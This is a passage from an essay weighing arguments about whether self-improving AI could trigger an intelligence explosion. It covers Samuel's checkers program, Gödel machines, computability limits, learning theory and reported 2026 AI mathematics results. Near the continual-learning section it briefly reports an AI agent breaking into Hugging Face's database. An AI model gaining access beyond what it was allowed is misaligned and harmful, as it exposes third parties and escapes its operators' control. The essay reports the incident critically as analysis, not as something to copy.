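Turing's proposal for learning machines is more useful here. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil. Turing saw a puzzle in how a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to determine what it does. He answered that only rules meant to hold temporarily change, while the rules for learning stay the same. In the spam filter, for example, training changes the weight on "prize" but not the formula for updating weights.

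### Samuel's checkers program

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned from play. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. To learn, the program compared its direct score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the program had undervalued the position, and it shifted its weights to narrow the gap. One copy kept adjusting its weights while it played against a copy with fixed weights. When the learner proved stronger, the other copy received its weights and the process continued.

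In 1959 Samuel reported that a checkers program could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. But he had supplied the list of features. The program could choose among them and weight them, but it couldn't create new ones.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener cited the program in 1960 as evidence that machines can exceed their designers' limitations. Samuel published a refutation the same year. He insisted that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set. He granted that a program might one day change its own rules, or even that one machine might design a more capable one, but only after someone had told it how.

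Samuel and Wiener could both appeal to the same program because "exceed" has at least three meanings.

| What the machine exceeds | What this means | Did Samuel's program do it? | Does Good's argument need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's skill | It does the task better than the programmer can | Yes, at checkers | Yes, at designing machines |
| The programmer's foresight | It finds things the programmer did not predict | Yes, it chose weights and moves that Samuel had not worked out | Yes, if its designs are to be better than its makers could find |
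| The programmer's purposes | It pursues goals that the programmer did not give it | No, it only tried to win | No |

Samuel's position is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. He allowed that a machine could design a more capable machine, which is what Good had in mind, and denied only that such a machine would have a will of its own.

This doesn't answer Wiener's warning that people who start a machine they can't easily stop should be sure the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. A program can pursue its stated goal perfectly and still do something its makers would hate. That is a serious safety problem, but it doesn't prevent the machine from improving itself.

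Some later critics still argue from purpose. In *AI and the Singularity*, Logan and Braga (2020) argued that computers will never be smarter than their creators because human intelligence includes purpose, values, curiosity and much else besides logic. Their main example concerns foresight instead. A detector in Washington State picked up a gravitational wave from two merging neutron stars, but software had rejected the matching signal from a detector in Louisiana because of a glitch there. Astronomers would have missed the event if one of them, Reed Essick, hadn't gone through the data himself. The programmers hadn't anticipated that case, and programmed rules often fail in this way. But one failure can't support Logan and Braga's conclusion that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence, especially since programmers can correct the rule.

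### Whether superhuman ability needs a higher class of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, who co-wrote the charge of fideism, also tried to refute Chalmers's argument mathematically. His 2012 paper *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* relies on computability theory, which classifies machines by what they could compute with unlimited time. Its standard model of a computer, the Turing machine, also has unlimited memory.

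Even a Turing machine can't compute everything. Turing proved in 1936 that none can solve the halting problem, which is deciding, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a program H could always decide this, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts D will stop and stopping if H predicts it won't. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist. A hypothetical machine that could solve the problem would belong to a higher class than Turing machines.

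Chalmers summarises Bringsjord's argument in his reply to critics. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary AI is at the level of a Turing machine.
2. A machine at that level cannot create one above it.
3. Superintelligence would have to be above it.
4. So no series of machines that begins with ordinary AI will reach superintelligence.

Premise 2 holds for machines that only take in and put out symbols. If program A writes program B and then B runs, a single Turing machine could carry out the whole sequence. B therefore computes nothing that a Turing machine could not, and the same is true of any programs added to the chain.

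But premise 3 has very little support. Chalmers points out that the abilities of mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all fit within the Turing level, and that Bringsjord gave no reason to think anyone is close to its upper end. Deep Blue belonged to the same class as earlier, much weaker chess programs. It won because it found better moves in the time available, and the classification doesn't depend on time. Strictly speaking, every real computer, like a pocket calculator, falls below a Turing machine because its memory is finite. The classification is too coarse to measure the differences in ability that matter to Good's argument.

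Bringsjord also argued that people are above the Turing level, which would put even human-level AI out of reach. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this. He adds that if some natural process lifts brains above the Turing level, engineers might be able to use that process too. A computer that controlled laboratory equipment might even assemble a device that uses it, which would be an exception to premise 2.

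William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, makes a broader point in *Will AI Succeed?*, his side of a proposed debate book with Bringsjord. He says that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has been accepted as widely as the halting proof. Cognition may still turn out not to be computable, but the critics have not yet proved it.

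Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sketched an impossibility proof without mentioning higher classes. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of how the program solved the problem, so it could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. But "can solve" here includes anything the program might do after any amount of rewriting, so the proof doesn't rule out a program rewriting itself to gain abilities it doesn't yet have.

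### Rice's theorem and the test for improvement

A machine that rewrites itself needs a test to tell good rewrites from bad ones, and Rice's theorem limits how general that test can be. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The halting problem implies that no program can tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Suppose such a tester, T, existed. To find out whether some program P ever stops, we could write a program Q that runs P, discards the result and then sorts its own input list. Q sorts lists correctly if P stops, and never reaches the sorting step if P runs for ever. Running T on Q would therefore show whether P stops, which no program can determine for every P.

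The construction used for "sorts lists correctly" also works for "designs better programs than the current version does", so there is no universal test for improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model of self-improving programs. Any machine, however intelligent, will face some rewrites that it can't classify as improvements or not.

A machine doesn't have to classify every possible rewrite of itself. It can discard the ones it can't assess and keep looking until it finds one it can. It can also set a time limit, for example by giving each candidate 1,000 design problems with an hour for each problem, and keeping the candidate if it solves more of them than the current version. This test always finishes, though it guarantees nothing about other problems. Human programmers can't decide whether arbitrary code will halt either, but they have improved software for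 decades.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) finds, contrary to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem can't in general be used to settle questions about traits such as being intelligent or safely contained. One reason for caution is that the theorem covers only what a program computes, while intelligence also depends on how long the computation takes. Two programs can give identical answers even though one takes a second and the other takes longer than the age of the universe.

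Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem posed by Rice's theorem, but he thinks they face others. A rewrite may improve a system's chess and worsen its poker, so somebody has to decide how much each game matters. The system would also have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he considers an unsolved problem. This testing problem is less serious where answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a person who could never find the two prime factors of a 40-digit number can check them by multiplying, but nobody has an equally reliable check for a ten-year research strategy.

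### The Gödel machine

If a program could overwrite every line its author wrote, the claim that machines only follow their programs would start to look rather empty. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then working in Lugano and Munich, designed such a program on paper. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose method of constructing statements that refer to themselves inspired it. It works like this:

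1. The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher.
2. It also has axioms, which describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
3. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. They can add only axioms and statements that follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of inference, so a false theorem can't get in unless an axiom is false.
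4. Each of these programs may also propose a rewrite of the machine's code.
5. The searcher looks for a proof that *u*(switch now) > *u*(keep searching), where *u* is the expected utility.
6. When it finds one, and there is still time to act on it, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

In the step 5 inequality, "keep searching" includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine switches only if it can prove that switching now beats waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, meaning optimal given the axioms, the goal and the initial searcher. He assumes the axioms are consistent.

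Suppose the machine finds a way to double the speed of one of its proof-searching routines. It only needs to prove that the time saved over its remaining lifetime outweighs the moment it takes to install the new code. It doesn't need to calculate its expected reward with and without the change. Schmidhuber likewise argues that the infinite range of cases covered by Rice's theorem hardly matters to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime.

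A Gödel machine could completely exceed its programmer's foresight and, if it worked well, the programmer's skill too. But it would remain tied to the programmer's purposes, as Samuel described. It could change its utility function only if it could prove that the change was better according to the old one. In an environment that rewards only pressing a lever, it might delete its proof searcher and become less intelligent, because that would serve its goal.

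So the design disproves the idea that a program must leave its own code unchanged. But nobody has got much practical use out of it, mainly because finding the proofs takes too long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program running time in proportion to its initial probability, which is lower for longer programs. If there are ten possible instructions, all equally likely, and the right program is 20 instructions long, its initial probability is 1 in 10^20. Even if it needs only one step per instruction, the search takes about 2 × 10^21 steps, or some 60,000 years at a billion steps a second. Every extra instruction multiplies the wait by about ten. Schmidhuber hopes that the machine will speed up its own searcher, but the unimproved searcher has to find the first speed-up. Designers can shorten the wait by giving the machine a head start towards useful proofs, but then they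 are doing some of the work themselves.

Faster hardware also can't remove some limits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up improvements that it can't prove. Yampolskiy adds a difficulty from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. The machine therefore can't use its own rules to prove that they are reliable, so it can't justify accepting a successor just because it reasons by the same rules. This probably makes proofs hardest for the most valuable rewrites, those whose successors will go on rewriting themselves.

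Schmidhuber argued that these restrictions shouldn't worry anyone, because people can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But people can make useful changes without proof. Engineers adopted larger neural networks because they performed better in experiments, without a theorem showing that they would. Schmidhuber's axioms can include probabilities, so his design could in principle use such evidence, but somebody still has to write axioms that describe an untidy world well enough. According to Zhang and colleagues, the working systems that his design inspired have replaced proofs with statistical estimates and test scores. This made the systems practical to run, but they no longer guarantee that a rewrite is useful.

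A program that is free to rewrite all of its own code won't necessarily improve much. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. It might gain 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, and after a few more passes it would find nothing left to improve. To gain more, it would need a new method of optimisation, a step that Samuel's program, with its fixed list of features, couldn't take.

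### Minds as systems that no algorithm can model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith don't rely on theorems about self-reference. Their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues from the nature of the brain:

1. To equal human intelligence, engineers would have to model or emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system at work.
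2. That is a complex system, whose parts keep changing how they interact and whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings.
3. Nobody can model such a system mathematically with the accuracy that emulation needs.
4. Computers can run only mathematical models.
5. So engineers cannot build a machine with general intelligence.

They contrast this with something like the solar system. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because the planets obey the same few laws throughout. No comparable laws govern a conversation between old friends. What one of them says next may depend on a joke from decades ago, and a later event such as a divorce may have changed what the joke means to them.

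Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and hadn't proved that nobody could develop other kinds of theory. He also argued that a perfect model may be unnecessary, and perhaps even unhelpful.

The second reply is stronger. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular afternoon next year, but a climate model can generate a realistic year of Parisian weather. In the same way, a machine can hold a good conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said. Landgrebe and Smith also argued in their book, published a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that machines would not master human language. They can answer that fluency isn't mastery, but then they need to specify what a machine with mastery could do that a fluent one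 can't.

Another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, had already raised a version of premise 3 with Chalmers. He thought the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers allowed one century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were rough guesses. They are enough for his argument, which claims only that AI will arrive within centuries, but they can't support a forecast for the next decade.

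Premise 1 is easier to reject. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without containing any model of his brain, and Good's machine has to be skilled at designing machines, which isn't the same as being a person. Igor Aleksander, an engineer who criticized Chalmers, had made the related assumption that we need complete knowledge of ourselves to design something more intelligent than us. Chalmers answered that artificial evolution and machine learning might produce intelligence by a quite different route, without anyone having that knowledge.

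Landgrebe and Smith's argument is harder to dismiss when it concerns the world a machine has to deal with. Markets, wars and scientific fields are complex systems too, and they keep producing new kinds of situations. A machine that learns from past examples may therefore lack representative ones, however many it has seen.

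## What bounds a machine that learns

The range of the training examples is one limit on a learned model. Critics also point to the training objective, the network's architecture and the fixed weights. The mathematics of training helps show how tight each limit is.

### What low training loss promises

Training searches for weights *w* that make the average loss over the examples as small as possible:

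*L*(*w*) = (1/*n*) × [loss(*f*(*x*₁, *w*), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*x*ₙ, *w*), *y*ₙ)]

Each of the *n* examples has an input *x* and a correct output *y*, and *f*(*x*, *w*) is the model's output when its weights are *w*. The loss is a penalty for a bad answer. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct output. When the spam filter gives a spam message a 0.62 probability of being spam, its loss on that message is 0.48. At a probability of 0.05, the loss would be 3.0.

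This formula covers only messages the filter has already seen. A program that stored every training message with its label would reduce the loss to zero but be useless on new messages. Low training loss therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the filter will classify new messages correctly.

It does guarantee something when the model is simple compared with the amount of data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a bound of this kind. Suppose the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

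error rate on new cases ≤ error rate on the examples + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

Here *K* is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest program that gives the same answers as the model. If an engineer trains a filter on a million messages and can compress the filter to 10,000 bits, then with 99 per cent probability its error rate on new messages is at most 5.9 percentage points higher than on the training messages. A filter that stores a list of all million messages takes up at least a million bits, which raises the margin to 59 points or more, a weaker guarantee than the 50 per cent error rate of a coin toss.

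The bound is guaranteed only when new cases come from the same source as the training data. When fraudsters change their methods, the guarantee no longer applies. The filter may still catch the new messages, but only a test can show whether it does. The formula therefore can't establish whether learned models succeed or fail outside their training distribution.

### Why there is sometimes a free lunch

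The no-free-lunch theorems look like a more general obstacle. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that if we average over all possible problems, every learning algorithm is equally accurate on cases outside its training data. For yes-or-no questions, that accuracy is 50 per cent.

For example, suppose messages differ only in whether they contain each of three words, so there are eight kinds of message, and a filter has seen the correct labels for six. The remaining two kinds could both be spam, both be legitimate, or be one of each in either order. Under the theorem's assumptions, these four possibilities are equally likely. Whatever the filter predicts, it gets both labels right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy on these two kinds is 50 per cent.

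This result depends on the theorem's assumption that the six known labels carry no information about the other two. In almost all the problems it averages over, the labels are as patternless as coin tosses. Fewer than one in a million long strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data have patterns, which let Goldblum and colleagues compress the labels of real datasets far below the length that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and found that the networks still learned to predict the outcomes. Even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones.

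Lattimore and Hutter showed in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that a preference for simplicity is enough to restore a free lunch, meaning that some learning algorithms do better than others on average. No real computer could run the best algorithms they describe to completion, but practical networks seem to have the same preference.

The theorem also applies to every learner, including people. If it ruled out a machine that learns to design better chips, it would rule out chip engineers too. It does rule out a learner that needs no assumptions about the world, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require one.

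### Objective and architecture

A badly chosen objective can limit a machine's ability. Pure imitation, for example, penalises a model for being more accurate than its sources. Suppose 70 per cent of the texts on some question give the wrong answer and 30 per cent give the right one. A model trained to predict these texts gets the lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.7. If it gave the right answer a probability of 0.95, its average loss would rise to 2.11.

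This is a good reason to doubt that a machine trained only to imitate people would overtake them. But developers can also reward correct answers instead of typical ones, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof even if no one has written it before. People still choose the objective, but objectives such as "prove this statement" or "make this chip use less power" don't limit the machine to human-level performance.

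The architecture determines which functions *f* the weights can produce. The simple spam filter adds up one weight per word. Suppose "winner" and "invoice" are each a sign of spam on their own, but a message containing both usually comes from a client called Winner Ltd. The filter needs a positive weight for each word, so the two together score even higher, and training cannot get the client's messages through. A network with one more layer can let them through, because it can include a unit that responds only when both words appear.

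By a known theorem, a neural network with enough weights can approximate practically any function. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, accepts the theorem but thinks it obscures a flaw in the design. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Developers use far more weights than the task needs so that training can find good ones. The result is a mass of numbers that nobody can take apart, so engineers can't easily remove a faulty piece, reuse a good one, or insert something they already know, such as a map of the building a robot will work in.

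Erden contrasts this with living things. In an experiment on fruit flies, a gene called *Eyeless* was active in the wing as well as the head, and the flies grew eye-like structures with light-sensitive cells there. The extra eyes had no proper nerve connections and couldn't see, but a small change in regulation was enough to run the whole programme for building an eye in a new place. Erden believes this kind of reuse explains why both evolution and technology have sped up, and that current networks have nothing like it.

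AI agents can reuse parts outside the network, though, by writing a program, saving it and calling it again, and programs are easy to take apart. Erden regards such hybrids as a partial solution because the network in the middle remains a black box. That is a serious problem for controlling the system, but it matters less for whether the system can improve. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without reading its genome, and engineers can likewise improve a training procedure without understanding the weights it produces.

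### Goals that nobody has reached

Erden also argues that no model, however large, can learn from data missing from its training set. A singularity would require machines to reach goals that nobody has reached, and by definition there are few data on how to do that. In his view, language models avoided this problem only because people had already put so much text on the internet, and that text needs no labelling when the task is to predict the next word. He doubts that anyone will soon have a comparable record of action in the physical world.

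His doubt about physical action is reasonable. The general argument is weaker, because a goal can be new even when the steps towards it are familiar. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, so the engineers had no examples of success, but they had plenty of data about rockets, orbits and radio. Similarly, a model with no example of a better AI system may have many examples of the mathematics, programming and experimental work that go into building one. It can also gather new data by trying things, at least where there is a reliable way to grade the results.

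So Erden's argument depends on how much the steps in building a much better AI differ from what a model has learned. The lack of examples of the finished product hardly matters if those steps are mostly familiar kinds of work in new combinations, but it matters a great deal if they require a kind of idea that nothing in the data resembles.

### Learning after release

Most released models have fixed weights, and one reason is that training a network on something new can make it worse at earlier tasks. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how. Task A has the loss (*a* + *b* − 2)², and training on it alone has left both weights at 1, where the loss is zero. Task B has the loss (*a* − 3)². If an engineer then trains the model on task B alone, *a* rises to 3 and *b* stays at 1, because task B's loss doesn't depend on *b*. The loss on task A increases from 0 to 4.

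The model could fit both tasks, since both losses are zero when *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. Training on the two tasks together would find those values, but training on task B alone provided no reason to change *b*. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Erden prefers "destructive adaptation" because new training overwrites the old knowledge, which doesn't fade from disuse.

One remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples in with the new ones. Erden calls this a workaround and says it becomes impractical for a machine that meets millions of different situations, because the store of old examples keeps growing. He finds that other remedies need conditions that are rare in real life, such as a signal marking when one task ends and another begins.

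He overstates the damage, however, when he writes that current methods "completely obliterate existing knowledge". Developers train chatbots in stages, first on text and then by reinforcement learning. If each stage erased what the model had learned before, the finished chatbot couldn't write a sentence. Forgetting is a matter of degree, and developers can limit it with small updates and a careful mix of data. They don't yet have a reliable way for a model to keep learning for years from whatever it encounters.

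Continual learning, the ability of a system to learn and keep new knowledge without losing the old, was still an open problem in 2026. In an interview quoted by The Week, Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in AI but said AI lacked continual learning.

In August 2026, Riemer and Peter responded to Altman's statement about the singularity by arguing that a released model is static and has no goals of its own, so it isn't a mind on its way to overtaking ours. An AI agent running on OpenAI's technology had recently broken into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Week, the two professors saw this as a gross security failure at OpenAI and warned that people who saw it as an AI awakening were falling for "anthropomorphic seduction".

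It is true that a break-in doesn't show that an agent has a will of its own, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require one. The claim that a released model is static can be answered in three ways.

One is in-context learning. The weights *w* may be fixed, but the output *f*(*x*, *w*) still depends on the input *x*, which can include a textbook, a failed attempt and an explanation of the failure. Erden objects that "learning" is the wrong word for this because the change is temporary, but it may last long enough to solve a single hard problem. In September 2026, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They solved it in 88 hours, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17, according to To Pontiki's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026). Agents working together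 like this can pass results to one another without any change to their weights.

External memory makes the adaptation last, because a system can save notes, programs and proofs and read them again later. Being fixed is no barrier in principle. In 1936 Turing described a machine whose table of rules never changes but which can carry out any program written on its tape. There are practical barriers, because the system has to find the right note at the right moment, and notes don't always replace practice, as in learning to swim.

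Developers can also train a successor on the old material together with everything people and models have discovered since the last version, which largely avoids forgetting. Erden's own comparison with evolution supports this reply. An animal's genome stays much the same throughout its life, but the lineage changes because the next generation has different genes. A series of fixed models can improve in the same way.

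Retraining is slow and expensive, so the lack of continual learning lengthens the generation time, the time from one AI system to the successor it helped build. That could make the loop slow, but it doesn't prevent it. Good's argument was about machines that design other machines, not about a single machine that never stops learning.

### Recombination and the mathematics of 2026

The common claim that learned models only recombine their data is interesting only if it means that they can't produce results or ideas beyond what people had already worked out. In a weaker sense the claim is true but rules nothing out, because every proof, whoever writes it, combines existing axioms and rules of inference.

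Mathematics is a good place to test it, since a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models still hadn't really succeeded with problems that required creativity.

In May, OpenAI announced a result on Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Its model recombined known tools, using them where no expert had thought to. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suspected that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

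The results soon became cheaper and more numerous. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, found with about $2,000 of computing in total. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours of computing. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

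One of the October results lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the matrices. When their size doubles, the best earlier method needs about 5.2 times as many steps, and the new one about 4.8 times. People had been lowering the exponent for decades, and the training data could not have contained a proof of the new value.

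A critic can reply that a new result may still come from old ideas, as some of the year's proofs did. OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. He thought a proof of the other half of the problem, the mass gap, was probably a long way off because there was no comparable work to build on. If he is right, the machines still depend on people for a starting point.

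Other proofs differed more from their sources. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had studied games in which players share entangled particles but can't communicate. In 2016 he proved that if the players can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning many at once falls at least polynomially as the number of games grows. He left open whether it falls exponentially, which is much faster, and an OpenAI model proved that it does. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof begins where his paper stopped but overcomes the limits of his strategy. About a month earlier, he had given the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

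The Unique Games Conjecture provides stronger evidence. It implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One example is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard algorithm always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

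OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove. Her husband published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She thought the proof read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and complained that it dropped the names of earlier works without explaining why. She also said it introduced a completely new construction. Moshkovitz knew the existing approaches as well as almost anyone and had no reason to overpraise the proof, so her remark about the construction is good evidence of a new idea. However, her judgement was an early one, and Aaronson wrote that people had understood hardly any of the released proofs at that point.

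Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist, was also struck by Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, he said no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools Claude chose. Shashua runs an AI startup that sells this sort of progress, so his enthusiasm is weaker evidence than Moshkovitz's.

Another version of the complaint is that a model trained on people's writing will repeat whatever most of them believe. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis test this. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Researchers assumed the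 hypothesis in hundreds of papers.

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm decides 3-SAT in fewer steps than the hypothesis allows and can also count the solutions. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of the proof confirms a slightly weaker limit on the number of steps, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The models had overturned an assumption found in much of their training material, though Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it in public.

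Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, then used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. To Pontiki reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, with over 17 million lines of Lean code. Mowshowitz cites a Proof of Atlas ranking in which OpenAI's October release alone included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The Unique Games and Riemann results were proofs, so the machines' successes were not limited to finding counterexamples.

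These results, and even the Unique Games proof alone, refute both the claim that a learned model can produce nothing new and the empirical reading of the critics' first premise, that a machine can do only what its makers foresaw or could have done themselves.

These results don't show that models are dependable everywhere outside their training data. OpenAI's model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given, and the company hasn't said which ones it failed on, so outsiders can't tell whether most of those needed a new kind of idea. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems came with checking code and that OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for just ten. Mathematics also requires no laboratory, and a wrong proof does little harm if a checker can reject it.

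People chose the problems as well. OpenAI instructed the model in its prompt to resolve the question even if it was open. In June, Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that a mathematician works on a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". Mowshowitz wrote in October that nobody could yet show AI was better than people at making conjectures, though he didn't expect that to last long.

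Ramamohan Paturi and Russell Impagliazzo, the computer scientists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, disagreed about the role people will have in research. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said that human creativity could still shape the frontier of research. Impagliazzo thought AI would do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, at least "until next year". Machines that chose their own research questions would change mathematics enormously, but Good's argument doesn't depend on them.

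The singularity depends on machines getting better at making machines, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't do that by itself. The matrix result comes closer, since training and running neural networks consists largely of multiplying matrices. A much faster method in practice would make the next model cheaper to build, and that model might find an even faster method. But the new exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and according to Mowshowitz, as of October nobody had found a case where the method was faster on a real computer.

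## Whether a model can learn from its own output

However cheap training becomes, models still need data to learn from. People produce a limited amount of text, so a series of models that each needed far more of it than the last would soon run short. Runaway improvement therefore requires models that can improve without ever more human-made data, and the obvious substitute is data that the models generate themselves. Some critics argue that this can't work, because a model's output contains nothing that the model hasn't already learned.

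### Two limits on information

These critics can appeal to a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *M* be some fact about the world, *X* the data that someone has collected about it, and *Y* anything a machine computes from *X* without looking at the world again. Then

*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *X*)

where *I* measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another.

Suppose the fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A text that gets such questions right nine times out of ten carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. A model that repeats the text correctly nine times out of ten will be right 82 per cent of the time, and its answer carries 0.32 bits. A second model that learns only from the first can't carry more than 0.32 bits, however long it trains. But *X* stands for all the data together, so a model trained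 on hundreds of independent texts on the question can be more reliable than any one of them.

A matching limit applies to programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first billion digits of π look patternless, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them, so their complexity is tiny. Now take a program that rewrites itself with no input from outside. Anyone can recreate its state after *t* steps by running the original and stopping at step *t*, so

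*K*(state after *t* steps) ≤ *K*(original) + *K*(*t*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant. Writing down a number as large as a trillion takes only about 40 bits, so a trillion steps of self-improvement add almost nothing. Random numbers can add as much complexity as anyone likes, but the computer scientist Leonid Levin proved that they can't be relied on to add information about anything in particular.

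Von Neumann, whom Zhang, Yuan and Zhang quote at length, thought that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines. He expected machines above that size to build others more complicated than themselves, in a process that could become "explosive". The complexity limit doesn't contradict him, though it looks like a proof that machines can build only simpler ones. By complication he meant the ability to do difficult things, and a short description can be enough for that.

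### What AlphaZero got from the rules of chess

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess without studying a single human game. Its makers gave it the rules and a neural network with random weights, and it repeated four steps:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and forecasts the result.
2. A search program uses these guesses to explore how the game might continue, and arrives at better probabilities for the moves.
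3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's and its forecast moves towards the actual result.

AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, although it used thousands of specialised chips. It learned for itself which features of a position to weigh, whereas Samuel had to give his checkers program a list.

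AlphaZero broke neither limit. The perfect but impractically slow chess algorithm that Bringsjord and colleagues mentioned is a short program, so perfect play has hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the rules. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a chess player's ability depends heavily on what they can work out in the time allowed. AlphaZero's training turned information it already had into a form it could use in seconds. Mathematics is similar, since every theorem AI proved in 2026 already followed from the axioms.

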